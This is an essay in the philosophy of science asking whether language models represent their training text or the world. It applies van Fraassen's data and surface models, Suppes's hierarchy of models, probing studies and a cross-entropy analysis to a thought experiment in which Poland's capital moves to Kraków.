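# Whether AI systems represent their data or the world

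## What it means for an AI system to represent something

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a city or a thermometer reading for a temperature. AI researchers often use the word for patterns of activity inside neural networks, and sometimes for whole trained models, but they disagree about what those patterns and models stand for. A language model learns from text, most of which is about things other than text. Its internal states might represent the text, the cities and people the text describes, both, or nothing.

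In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) separates facts about text from facts about cities by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news travels slowly, so for a while most people still complete the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a language model that hasn't been retrained. The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to name capitals, but still correct if its task is to predict the most likely next word in human writing.

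The printed sentence is false either way, because the meaning of English words doesn't depend on what prints them. Whether anything in the model is mistaken about Poland is harder to answer and depends on what the model's states represent.

### Vehicle, content, target

The vehicle is the thing that does the representing. In a brain it might be the firing of a group of neurons, and in a language model a pattern of activity across one layer of the network. The term is useful because, as Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation*, one can talk about a vehicle without deciding what it represents, or whether it represents anything. The target is what a representation is about. The content is how the representation presents its target as being, and it may be false.

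Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, uses a chess program to distinguish a representation's target from its content. In an endgame, the program needs a table showing where each piece would stand a few moves ahead. But the table it builds describes a different position, which happens to be a stalemate, so the program rejects a move for no good reason. The table is the vehicle. Its target is the position that would follow the moves, because the table's job at that point in the computation is to supply that position. Its content is the stalemate. Cummins argues that error is a mismatch between target and content, so whatever fixes the target must be independent of whatever fixes the content.

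To misrepresent a target is to represent it as being some way it is not, which differs from not representing it at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) makes this distinction a condition on any theory of scientific models, since J. J. Thomson's model of the atom is inaccurate but still a model of the atom. The two readings of the Kraków story differ in the same way. If the AI model's state has Poland's capital as its target, it misrepresents the capital. If its target is instead the statistics of text, it does not represent the capital and so cannot be wrong about it.

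Theories of representation have often had trouble explaining how a representation can be wrong. Martínez illustrates this with a toy theory that nobody holds, on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a red wall causes a certain state in an observer, and a white wall under a hidden red bulb causes the same state, the observer facing the white wall has surely made a mistake. But on the toy theory the state is correct, because it represents "a red wall, or a white wall under a red bulb", and one of those is there. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A theory on which every state comes out correct has failed to fix a target, because a target has to be something that a state can get wrong.

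The toy theory works no better for the language model. The state behind the answer "Warsaw" occurs when Warsaw is the capital and texts say so, but also when the capital has moved to Kraków and texts still name Warsaw. If the state represents whatever accompanies it, its content is "Warsaw is the capital, or people write as if it were", which remains true after the move. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection to researchers who infer what a network represents from correlations alone. When somebody sees a dog, light reflects off the dog and forms an image on the retina. The resulting perception correlates with the dog, the light and the image, so correlation alone cannot show that it represents the dog. For a model trained on text, the causal chain is longer, running from a government's decision through news reports and copied sentences to a file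 of training data.

Cummins selects a link by asking what the state is for. Ruth Millikan, whose own theory also ties representation to function, thinks he leaves something out. In *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan (2021) objects that the chess program's table could stand for any position, depending on how it is read, and that only the way the rest of the program is built to use the table makes one reading correct. The objection seems sound, and it matters for neural networks, where nobody has labelled the rows and columns. A pattern of activity has no obvious reading apart from what later layers do with it.

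### For its users, or within the system

"What does this represent?" can mean what something represents for onlookers or what it represents for the system it is part of. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but, as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads them. The rings represent the tree's age for onlookers but represent nothing for the tree. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about knowledge. People learn about the world from a dictionary and about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, yet neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

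One question about a trained model is what it represents for the people who use it, and the answer may depend largely on their purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses an extreme view, from the philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. The usual objection is that nobody could learn anything about Madagascar from the shaker, and a useful model has to support conclusions about its target. But the example still shows that what is inside an object can do little to determine what the object represents.

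The other question is what the model's internal states represent in the processing that produces its outputs. The users' intentions do not settle this. A forecaster may treat a network's output as a statement about tomorrow's rain regardless of what the units in its middle layers represent, if they represent anything.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes nearly the same distinction between a relational conception, which concerns a model and its target, and a functional conception, which concerns activity inside the network and its effects on behaviour. The two conceptions can give different answers. Duede holds that deep learning models do represent their targets, much as highly idealised scientific models do, but that the evidence does not justify reading individual units and weights as standing for individual aspects of those targets.

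Landau and Keren observe that in machine learning, a "representation" is usually just an internal encoding of data that a model can use in some operation. This usage is harmless, but it doesn't specify whether the encoding represents the data or the world.

### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Williams's example, a model might split "statistical relationship" into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. If a layer has *n* units, its activations at one moment define a point in an *n*-dimensional space, so two such points can be compared by the distance and direction between them.

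Developers begin with next-token prediction, also known as pre-training. They feed the model text from the training data, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the connection weights, the numbers that govern how one layer affects the next, to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text without checking whether the text is true.

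Most developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's responses and record which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and developers use its scores to update the language model's weights. Developers also reward outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Both methods can penalize an answer even if it is a likely continuation of the text.

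### The candidate targets

These stages of training suggest at least four things that a language model might have as its target.

The narrowest candidate for what an AI system might represent is its training set. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes language models in roughly these terms, as systems meant to capture statistical properties of the sequences in their training corpus. A wider candidate is the distribution of text from which the training set is a sample. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) says that such models approximate a "true" probability distribution over text and its underlying structure. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) takes a similar view, on which asking a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics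 of human writing. A question about where Frodo went at the end of his travels has the same form, although no fact about the real world answers it.

The third candidate is the class of texts that the model's developers consider appropriate. Developers who tune a model for dialogue want suitable replies, which may be rare in the training data. The last candidate is the facts that the texts describe. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the training data set the standard of correctness for a purely pre-trained model's states, even if some of those states represent the world. They argue that human raters who reward truthfulness can make truth part of that standard. Some descriptions fit more than one candidate. According to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), these systems model texts, or "more precisely" the world as human experience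 recorded it in texts.

The candidates give different verdicts on the same answer, and the verdicts change at different times.

| Candidate target | "Warsaw" while most writers have not caught up | "Warsaw" once everybody writes "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|
| The training set | Correct | Correct |
| The wider distribution of text | Correct | Error, if the distribution is the current one |
| Texts the makers count as appropriate | Depends on what the makers and raters know | Error, if they want current answers |
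| The facts | Error | Error |

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained language models from scratch on Polish text written before 1918 and tested one of them on eight prompts that call for later facts. Given a prompt about the heaviest fighting of the Warsaw Uprising, which modern readers place in 1944, the model answered 1830/1, the date of an earlier Warsaw uprising. Given one about when Poland joined the European Union, it answered 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one. The model scored 2.58 bits per byte on the correct modern completions, compared with 0.19 for Bielik, a modern Polish model, where a lower score means better prediction.

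The period model does badly when judged by present-day text or facts, but 1830/1 is a reasonable answer given its own corpus. The answer doesn't show whether the model represents the old texts or the old world, because there really was an uprising in Warsaw in 1830. Distinguishing the two requires cases in which the records disagree with the facts. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) proposes a test of this kind, in which a system that works with content should keep tracking that content when it diverges from the statistics of text.

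Some researchers doubt that accuracy about any target is the right measure of a representation. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the realist view that an internal model of the world should correspond to reality with a pragmatist view that it should be useful. A hunting tiger needs to represent where its prey is and what it can do about it, but doesn't need to simulate every particle. This is a good reason to expect representations to be selective, but they still need a target, since the tiger can be wrong about where its prey is.

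A system as a whole and the states inside it can also have different targets. Williams describes a possible model whose overall task is to produce likely text, and which has to imitate someone who knows little geography. The model might start from a representation of the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Its output would be judged by how likely the text is, even though the representation it started from would be judged by whether it matches the facts. Finding out whether a model works this way requires examining its internal states.

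### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. The network itself stays fixed. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) offers a typical case. The researchers recorded a model's activations just before it replied "True" or "False" to a statement, and trained probes to predict the reply. In symbols, the probe computes

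P(True | *x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe predicts well on examples it has not seen, the activations carry information about the property. What else follows is less obvious, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, much as a forester reads the rings of a tree.

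Researchers can address that weakness with an intervention, in which they change the activations directly and see whether the output changes as predicted. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on models that had to name a country's capital. At certain layers the network added a particular vector, a list of numbers, to its activations, which moved the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters extracted this vector and added it while the model was processing other prompts, the model tended to produce "Beijing" where it would otherwise have produced "China". The added vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but when the intervention works, it shows that the network uses the vector, which no probe can show.

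The example of Poland and Warsaw does not show what the vector stands for. Warsaw is Poland's capital, but the two names also tend to appear together in ordinary writing, so the vector might capture the relation between a country and its capital, or only the tendency of certain words to appear together. Williams suggests that countries such as Australia and Nigeria would make better test cases, because writers probably pair them more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals.

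## Van Fraassen's data models and surface models

A language model is connected to Poland through text that people have written, and scientists also study the world indirectly. They compare their theories with tables and curves made from their readings, and the readings are themselves a step removed from the world. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen describes these steps in *Scientific Representation* (2008). He is an empiricist who thinks that science aims to be right about what people can observe, and that someone can accept a theory while staying neutral about what it says of things they can't observe.

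### From phenomenon to theory

Atwood's machine, an eighteenth-century device that van Fraassen discusses in a 2012 article on measurement, can illustrate the steps. Two weights hang from the ends of a string over a pulley. If they are 51 and 49 grams, the heavier one takes about 3.2 seconds to fall a metre, which is slow enough for a person to time, whereas a dropped stone takes about 0.45 seconds.

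The moving weights are the phenomenon, van Fraassen's word for any observable object, event or process. An experimenter times the fall repeatedly and writes down 3.1, 3.3 and 3.2 seconds. These readings are measurement outcomes, and van Fraassen calls their contents "appearances". According to Monton's *Critical Notice* (2009), van Fraassen admits that he was slow to see the importance of separating appearances from phenomena. Van Fraassen (2007) also includes among the appearances frequency counts and the pictures that astronomers make from the output of radio telescopes.

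The experimenter then summarises the readings in a data model, which might be a table of average times: 1.6 seconds for the first 25 centimetres, 2.3 for 50, 2.8 for 75 and 3.2 for the full metre. In other experiments it might be a table of relative frequencies, showing how often each outcome occurred.

A surface model smooths out the table. The experimenter draws a curve through the four points, with the distance in metres equal to about 0.098 times the square of the time in seconds. The curve gives a position for every instant, including those when nobody pressed the stopwatch, and leaves out the scatter in the readings. If the data model consists of relative frequencies, the surface model replaces them with probabilities, which can vary continuously.

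In *On the pragmatic equivalence between representing data and phenomena*, Nguyen (2016) describes how scientists throw out anomalous readings, allow for measurement error, and then usually idealise what remains, often by fitting a curve that meets certain theoretical requirements. Nguyen calls the result a data model. Van Fraassen's separate term, "surface model", is still useful because summarising and smoothing are different operations and either can go wrong.

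The last step is the theoretical model. Newton's mechanics supplies a mathematical structure containing two bodies, a string under tension and a constant acceleration. The experimenter's table doesn't include the tension. The theory fits if the curve matches the part of the structure that gives position over time. Van Fraassen calls this match an embedding. Whether it holds doesn't depend on anyone's purposes or beliefs, as Muller (2009) explains in *The insidiously enchanted forrest*, because both sides of the match are mathematical structures. The weights themselves are not mathematical structures, and whether a theory that fits the curve also fits the weights is a separate dispute.

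### Suppes's hierarchy

Van Fraassen's scheme descends from an older and more detailed one. In *Models of Data*, Suppes (1962) argues that a hierarchy of models stands between a theory and an experiment, and works through an example from psychology. A person sits in front of a panel with two keys and presses one of them on each of 600 trials. After each press, one of two lights comes on and reinforces the key below it.

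The theory under test describes how people learn from the lights. On each trial, the person presses the left key with probability *p*. If the left light comes on, *p* becomes (1 − θ)*p* + θ for the next trial, and if the right light comes on, it becomes (1 − θ)*p*. The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how fast the person learns. With θ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.55 or falls to 0.45.

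No laboratory record has the form of this theory's models, because they contain infinite sequences of trials and θ, which nobody observes. The record might consist of 40 people's sequences, out of 4<sup>600</sup> that any one person could produce. Suppes therefore places a model of the experiment between the theory's models and the record. This model gives the probability of each light after each key. The model of the data is on the next level down and is built from the recorded sequences. Questions of experimental design, such as which key goes on the left, are below that. The lowest level contains everything that experimenters try to hold steady without formalising it, including noises, odours and the phases of the moon.

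Suppes doesn't count every record as a model of the data. In logic, a model of a theory is a structure in which the theory's sentences are true, and he uses the word in the same sense for experiments. The record has to fit the model of the experiment, which means the lights came on about as often as the experimenter intended. He lists statistical tests of whether the frequencies are the same for every subject (homogeneity), stay constant over the trials (stationarity), and don't depend on what happened earlier (order). Some experimenters arranged for exactly six of every ten presses of a key to earn a reinforcement. This made the overall frequency right, but the sequence was far too regular to be random.

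These tests show whether researchers ran the experiment well, not whether the learning theory is true. Suppes complains that researchers had taken badly run experiments as refuting theories that they never really tested.

Muller finds it curious that van Fraassen doesn't use this hierarchy and puts only one level, the surface model, between the data and the theory. One level is enough for many purposes. But Suppes's lower levels cover people's decisions about what to record and under what conditions, which matter a great deal when the data are text.

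### What makes something a measurement

Van Fraassen holds that a physical interaction counts as a measurement only relative to a theory, which classifies the object and lays out the states it could be in. He calls this range of states a logical space. In an example that Nguyen discusses, van Fraassen measures the pressure of a tyre. He places the tyre in a logical space whose dimensions are pressure, volume and temperature, and the outcome represents the tyre as being in one region of that space.

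Atwood's machine shows how much the theory contributes. If one ignores friction and the mass of the pulley, it follows from Newton's laws that the weights accelerate at

*a* = *g*(*M* − *m*)/(*M* + *m*)

where *M* and *m* are the two masses and *g* is the acceleration of a freely falling body. An experimenter who knows both masses can time the descent and calculate *g*, although nothing in the room has fallen freely. Another experimenter, who already knows *g* and one of the masses, can use the same times to calculate the other mass. The stopwatch readings are identical. What they measure depends on the theory and on what the experimenter already knows.

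This looks circular, since scientists also learn what a quantity is by measuring it. Early thermometers had this problem. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer may agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, and nobody could check either one against the temperature itself. As Monton reports, van Fraassen thinks that people have access to a measured quantity only through measurement. On his account, which Muller summarises, theory and measurement improve by turns. A better theory justifies better instruments, whose results then support or undermine the theory, and the facts do not determine every choice made along the way.

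If a theory is used to interpret its own evidence, every result could in principle be made to fit it. Van Fraassen (2012) addresses this problem with a requirement he calls empirical grounding. It must be possible to determine the value of each theoretical quantity from data, using the theory where necessary, and different ways of determining it must agree. For example, *g* can be measured with a pendulum as well as with Atwood's machine. If the pendulum gave 9.8 metres per second squared and Atwood's machine gave 9.1, something would be wrong with the theory or with one of the experiments.

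### Empirical adequacy

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen argued that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if all the actual observable phenomena in its domain, including those nobody ever measures, fit inside one of its models. His 2008 book adds an account of this fit, in which scientists represent the phenomena in data models and surface models and check whether these fit into the theory's models.

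An empirically adequate theory can be false. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background against which every body is either at rest or moving. Suppose one version of his theory places the solar system at rest in absolute space, and another has it drifting at a constant speed. Both versions predict the same motions of the planets relative to one another, so every surface model that fits one fits the other. At most one version is true, but van Fraassen is content to leave open questions such as which one it is.

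Whether a theory is adequate also depends on which phenomena it is supposed to cover. This is easy to overlook in physics, where everybody agrees that a theory of Atwood's machine should cover the weights and not the stopwatches, but there is no such agreement about text.

### A corpus in place of a laboratory

Van Fraassen developed his scheme for science done with instruments, and Suppes, Muller, Nguyen and Monton do not discuss language models. The scheme extends fairly naturally to language models, but none of these writers makes that extension.

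| Step | Atwood's machine | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The moving weights | Poland's having its capital in Warsaw |
| Measurement outcomes | Stopwatch readings | Sentences that people wrote |
| Data model | Table of average times | Counts of which token follows which context |
| Surface model | Smooth curve of distance against time | Smoothed next-token distribution |
| Theoretical model | Newton's mechanics | None that researchers agree on |

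Older language models followed the middle steps almost literally. Engineers counted how often each word came after each short string of words, then adjusted the counts so that combinations missing from the corpus received a small probability instead of zero. This adjustment, called smoothing, was hard to avoid. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> strings of twenty tokens, so almost every string that a model will ever process is missing from the table of counts.

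Nobody compiles such a table for a modern network, but the training text affects the network's average penalty over that text only through the counts of how often each context occurs and how often each token follows it. The smoothing comes mostly from the network's shared weights. When training adjusts them on one sentence about Poland, the predictions for differently worded sentences about Poland change too.

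The comparison is weak in several places, the first of which is curation. Developers filter their text and remove duplicates, much as an experimenter throws out bad readings, but an experimenter has a theory of what makes a reading bad. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 completions of "the capital city of Poland is". Of these, 970 are "Warsaw", including 400 from copies of a single news report. Removing the copies lowers the share of "Warsaw" from 97% to 95%. The developers should remove them if the completions are evidence about Poland, since the copies then amount to one reading written down 400 times, but the copies are part of the phenomenon if the phenomenon is what people find when they read.

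Suppes's tests raise the same difficulty. Text from different authors is not homogeneous, and what people write about a country's capital changes if the capital moves. Later texts are also not independent of earlier ones, because writers copy each other. Corpora are not designed to record experiments, and by Suppes's standard a corpus would be a poor record of a well-run one.

Tokenisation causes a different problem. In physics, the theory supplies the logical space, but a language model's possible outcomes are tokens, and developers usually choose these with an algorithm that joins character strings which often occur together. "Warsaw" might be a single token while "Kraków" is several, and "Krakow", without the accent, might divide differently again. The model therefore assigns probabilities to pieces of spelling, and somebody has to combine the right ones to get a forecast about cities.

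The most serious gap is the lack of an accepted theory of what a sentence measures. Someone who writes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland may have checked, may be repeating an old textbook, or may be writing dialogue for a novel. A historian has methods for sorting these cases, and could use them to treat some sentences as evidence about Poland and others as evidence about the writer. Next-token prediction doesn't require this sorting. A model that predicted text perfectly would resemble an empirically adequate theory of text, but whether it also contained a theory of Poland would be a further question.

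### What next-token training rewards

The mathematics of training shows what counts as perfect prediction. Take one context, such as the unfinished sentence about Poland. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that token *i* comes next in the training distribution, and *q*<sub>i</sub> the probability that the model assigns to it. When token *i* does come next, the model incurs a penalty of −ln *q*<sub>i</sub>. The penalty is small if the model thought the token likely and large if it did not. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The average penalty is the cross-entropy, and adding and subtracting Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub> divides it in two:

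−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *q*<sub>i</sub> = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub> + Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*p*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>) = H(*p*) + KL(*p*||*q*)

The term H(*p*) is the entropy of the text, which is the part of its unpredictability that no model can remove for that context. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of using *q* when the true distribution is *p*. It is never negative. For any positive number *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, and the two are equal only when *x* = 1. Putting *q*<sub>i</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub> in place of *x* and summing over the tokens that can occur gives

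−KL(*p*||*q*) = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*q*<sub>i</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub>) ≤ Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> − Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ≤ 0

and the divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p*. So the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text.

Return to the 1,000 completions, with 970 for "Warsaw" and 30 for other answers, counted together as one outcome. Assume that Warsaw is in fact the capital and the other 30 are mistakes, jokes or fiction. A model that assigns 0.97 to "Warsaw" has an average penalty of

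−0.97 ln 0.97 − 0.03 ln 0.03 ≈ 0.135 nats

A model that assigns 0.999 has an average penalty of

−0.97 ln 0.999 − 0.03 ln 0.001 ≈ 0.208 nats

The second forecast is closer to the truth about Poland but scores worse. The difference would be larger if the capital had moved to Kraków and the 30 completions were the up-to-date ones. A model that then put 0.97 on "Kraków" and 0.03 on "Warsaw" would have an average penalty of about 3.4 nats, roughly 25 times the minimum.

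The derivation identifies the best probabilities for a given context, but it doesn't establish that the target of a language model is text, because a network could arrive at 0.97 in different ways. The network might store something like the count, or it might work as Williams imagines, starting from the actual capital and adjusting for what people write.

The derivation also applies to one context at a time, and most contexts contain more text than a single sentence. Suppose that 950 of the completions come from encyclopaedias and news reports, where 948 are "Warsaw", and the other 50 come from fiction and joke forums, where only 22 are. The totals are still 970 and 30. A model that can tell the two groups apart minimises its average penalty by assigning about 0.998 to "Warsaw" in the first group and 0.44 in the second, which lowers the penalty from 0.135 nats to about 0.049. Training thus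 rewards a model for separating fact from fiction wherever the surrounding text indicates which is which, but not for correcting an error that the encyclopaedias and news reports all share.

If *p* is the frequencies in the training corpus, the best *q* reproduces the raw table, which makes it a data model with no smoothing. When a context occurs only once and is followed by "Warsaw", this *q* gives "Warsaw" a probability of 1 in that context. Developers therefore test their models on text held out from training, where a memorised table does badly. Whether doing well on new text requires a world model is an experimental question that the formula doesn't settle.

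### Instruments that learn

A language model enters this scheme after people have made the records, but a network can also help make them. Suppose the experimenter with Atwood's machine films the falling weight instead of timing it with a stopwatch, and trains a network to output the weight's position in each frame, using labels read off a ruler. The trained network turns signals, here pixel brightness, into measurement outcomes. The experimenter then builds the data model from these outcomes.

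The network's intended target is much clearer than a language model's. The labels are positions, so if the network outputs 40 centimetres when the weight has fallen 60, it has made an error, however common 40 was in the training films. The experimenter also has a theory of the ruler, the camera and the weights that explains why these outputs should count as measurements of position.

The network may still be getting the position from something other than the weight. If every training film used the 51-gram and 49-gram weights, started at the moment of release and showed a clock in the corner, the time would fix the position. The network could ignore the weight, read the time from the clock and output the matching point on the curve. It would do equally well on new films of the same kind. But if the experimenter then swaps the 49-gram weight for one of 45 grams, the heavier weight falls a metre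 in about 1.8 seconds, while the network outputs about 32 centimetres for that time.

An experimenter who trusted these outputs would be badly misled, since they form a smooth curve that fits a Newtonian model very well, but the model is the one for the old weights. The fit comes from the labels in the training films. The experimenter could find the fault at once with a ruler, which measures the position independently of the network. On van Fraassen's view, the ruler is another measuring instrument, and its readings also count as measurements only relative to a theory.

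## Whether representing the data amounts to representing the world

An experimenter can expose the faulty network with a ruler, but is still comparing one set of readings with another. If every check on a data model produces more data, it isn't obvious that anyone ever compares a theory with the falling weights themselves. Van Fraassen raises this problem against his own account in *Scientific Representation* and calls it the loss of reality objection.

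### The loss of reality objection

An embedding matches a theory to a surface model, but a herd of deer is not a mathematical structure, so an embedding cannot match a theory to the herd itself. The objector concludes that the theory matches only people's descriptions of the deer. Muller, whom Nguyen quotes, complains that such a description is a stand-in: "We don't want simulacra. We want the real thing."

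One possible solution is that the herd has its own structure, made up of the individual deer and the physical relations among them, and that a theory can match this structure directly. Van Fraassen thinks this explains nothing, just as it explains nothing to say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". He also denies that a phenomenon determines which structures are data models of it. Researchers can describe a herd by its size, the ages of its members or their family ties, and their choice depends on what they want to know.

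The objection draws on the distinction between data and phenomena in James Bogen and James Woodward's *Saving the Phenomena* (1988). Data are the records that an experiment produces, and phenomena are what the records are evidence for. One of their examples, as Nguyen describes it, is the discovery of weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between subatomic particles. The data included photographs from a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicists' theory is about the particles, but if theories represented only data, it would have to be about the photographs, which seems absurd.

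Bogen and Woodward count some unobservable interactions as phenomena, whereas van Fraassen's phenomena are all observable. The objection is no easier for him to answer, because if theories represent only data, they don't represent observable things such as deer either. Although his empiricism allows doubt about neutrinos, he doesn't doubt that deer exist.

### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who studies the deer population of Princeton. She has graphed the population over time, using samples taken by field researchers. She also has a model of its growth that accounts for lush gardens, culling and the town's experiments with deer birth control. The model fits the graph, but a philosopher asks her whether it also fits the actual deer population.

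She should answer, according to van Fraassen, that the graph is her representation of the population's growth, so for her the two questions are the same. If she wants to doubt that the model fits the deer, she has to withdraw the graph. The argument behind this answer is scattered through his book, and Nguyen reconstructs it in roughly these steps:

1. The scientist uses the model to predict something about the deer.
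2. To do this, she has to locate the deer in the model's logical space, the range of states that the model allows.
3. She locates them with the graph, and in doing so she represents the population as having certain sizes at certain times.
4. In representing the population this way, she commits herself to believing that it had those sizes.
5. If she said that the model fits the graph but perhaps not the deer, she would be doubting something that she has committed herself to believing.
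6. She cannot coherently do that while she keeps the graph.

The second step relies on a comparison with maps. Even a perfect map is useless to a walker who can't tell where she is on it. Similarly, a weather model describes many possible sequences of weather, and forecasters have to enter today's conditions before it can forecast tomorrow's.

The last step relies on Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining, and I don't believe that it is raining" could be true, for example if the speaker is in a room without windows. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because in asserting the first half the speaker commits to a belief that they deny having in the second. Van Fraassen calls this kind of statement a pragmatic contradiction. A pragmatic tautology is a statement that could be false but that the speaker cannot sensibly deny.

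An example with numbers shows how this differs from a logical tautology. Suppose the graph puts the population at 500, give or take 50, and the model gives 490. But the field researchers never got into the gardens, and there are really 700 deer. The model then fits the graph but not the deer, so the two claims are logically independent. Even so, the scientist can't present the graph as her account of the population and add that the model may not fit the deer. She would in effect be saying that there are about 500 deer and that, for all she knows, there aren't.

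Only she is in this position. A colleague who has seen the gardens can say that the graph is wrong, and she can too once she has stopped using it. Van Fraassen accepts this, and claims only that the two questions are the same "for us", meaning whoever is using the data model at the time.

The reply also applies only to what the graph shows. If the graph ends in 2025, the scientist can accept all of it and still doubt that the model will fit the deer in 2026. This limits the reply because empirical adequacy also covers phenomena that nobody has recorded.

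### Representing without believing

Nguyen rejects the fourth step. A caricaturist can represent Margaret Thatcher as draconian by drawing her with horns and a tail, without believing that she was draconian. The caricaturist may have only a vague idea of who Thatcher was. Saying that Thatcher was draconian would commit the caricaturist to believing it, but drawing her that way does not, because a drawing is not an assertion.

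A defender of van Fraassen might weaken the step, so that representing something in a certain way commits a person only to not believing the opposite. Nguyen answers with the example of a Conservative cartoonist who accepts a commission from the Labour Party because he needs the money. He draws Thatcher with horns and a tail while praising her aloud. His situation is odd, but he isn't contradicting himself.

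Another repair of the argument starts with a scientist who takes the graph to be accurate. Nguyen concedes that the later steps are then plausible, since taking a graph to be accurate involves believing what it shows. But this belief was supposed to follow from merely using a model, and people use models without believing what they show. Climate scientists run models on a scenario called RCP2.6, though Nguyen thinks nobody believed emissions cuts would be nearly as steep as it requires. Someone can also use Ptolemy's astronomy to predict a planet's position without believing that the planets move as Ptolemy thought.

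These cases show that people can get predictions from a model without believing its inputs. Van Fraassen's equivalence still seems right if it is limited to people who vouch for their data. His deer scientist offers the graph as her answer to how many deer there are, rather than as a scenario to explore, so she can't doubt it without taking her answer back.

This repair doesn't answer Nguyen's further objection. Van Fraassen's scientist is defending the accuracy of her model, but the philosopher could have asked why the model represents the deer at all. Someone can doubt that it does without falling into Moore's paradox. Similarly, someone who denies that a caricature of David Cameron represents Thatcher isn't committed to any view of Thatcher's character. Van Fraassen assumes that the graph's target is the deer, but with language models the target is what is in dispute.

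### Judgements and causes

Ghins (2011), in *Scientific Representation and Realism*, agrees that a scientist can't call a theory adequate while doubting the data model she has chosen. But he thinks this settles only how theories relate to data models, not how data models relate to things.

Ghins's own account begins with what he calls ontic judgements, which attribute properties to real things. For example, someone looks at a desk and judges that it has four sides, two of them longer than the others. If the judgement is true, the desk has four sides, and no gap remains between the judgement and the desk. Measurement adds numbers for the lengths, and the resulting data model can inform people about the desk only because the judgements behind it are true.

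Ghins also uses the word "represent" more narrowly than van Fraassen. He thinks representing always links two structures, so a data model of the desk represents the pattern of lengths somebody has picked out, and merely denotes the desk. This difference in usage reflects a disagreement about measurement. Van Fraassen holds that a measurement shows how a thing looks from some point of view. Ghins replies that if the pressure of a gas is one atmosphere, this is true no matter who says it, and that the gas has some pressure whether or not anybody makes a judgement about it.

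Ghins's account gets the case of the 700 deer right. The judgement that there are about 500 is false because there are 700, whatever the scientist can coherently say. It is less clear how a judgement comes to be about a particular herd or desk. Ghins holds that true judgements correspond to real things, but he admits that he knows of no satisfactory theory of how they do so. The question of how a graph can be about the deer may well arise for thoughts too.

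Gentile (2017), in *The Scope of the Construction of Experience in Empiricist Structuralism*, argues that van Fraassen can't treat data and phenomenon as the same even for practical purposes, because one phenomenon has many appearances. For example, a count on foot might give 500 deer and a count from the air 650. Van Fraassen could reply that the scientist will vouch for one count or some compromise, and that whatever she settles on will be, for practical purposes, the same as the phenomenon. But until she settles, she is asking which count is right about the deer, and that question makes sense to her. She can therefore notice the difference between the data and the deer without a colleague pointing it out.

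Gentile uses causation to connect data models to phenomena. The proposal adapts John Locke's theory of perception, on which people know that outside things exist because those things cause ideas in their minds. Measurements are likewise effects of what they measure. When different procedures agree, Gentile thinks, scientists have good reason to infer that the data model fits the structure of the phenomenon. Ghins also relies on agreement, and requires that the methods be independent. Van Fraassen doesn't think anyone is obliged to accept such an inference but, as Gentile points out, he allows people to make it. Agreement among texts is weaker evidence, though, because writers copy one another.

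### How much depends on the user

In *Users, Structures, and Representation*, Frisch defends an account like van Fraassen's, mainly because structural matches are too easy to find. A blank sheet of paper has so many tiny bumps that some mapping pairs them with the streets of Paris, but nobody could use the paper to find the Louvre. Frisch argues that the way people use a model determines which mapping is intended. On his account, users first describe the phenomenon as having a certain structure, then take a model to represent the phenomenon as described.

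If nothing represents without a user, a theory might seem to cover only the cases that somebody has modelled. Van Fraassen discusses a colony of bacteria that grew in Antarctica long before there were people. He says a theory of growth is adequate to the colony as long as it offers a structure that would fit if somebody used it. Frisch thinks this answer works for the bacteria, because biologists model other colonies all the time and their practice settles how they would model this one. He calls this a horizontal extension of a theory, from some phenomena to others of the same kind.

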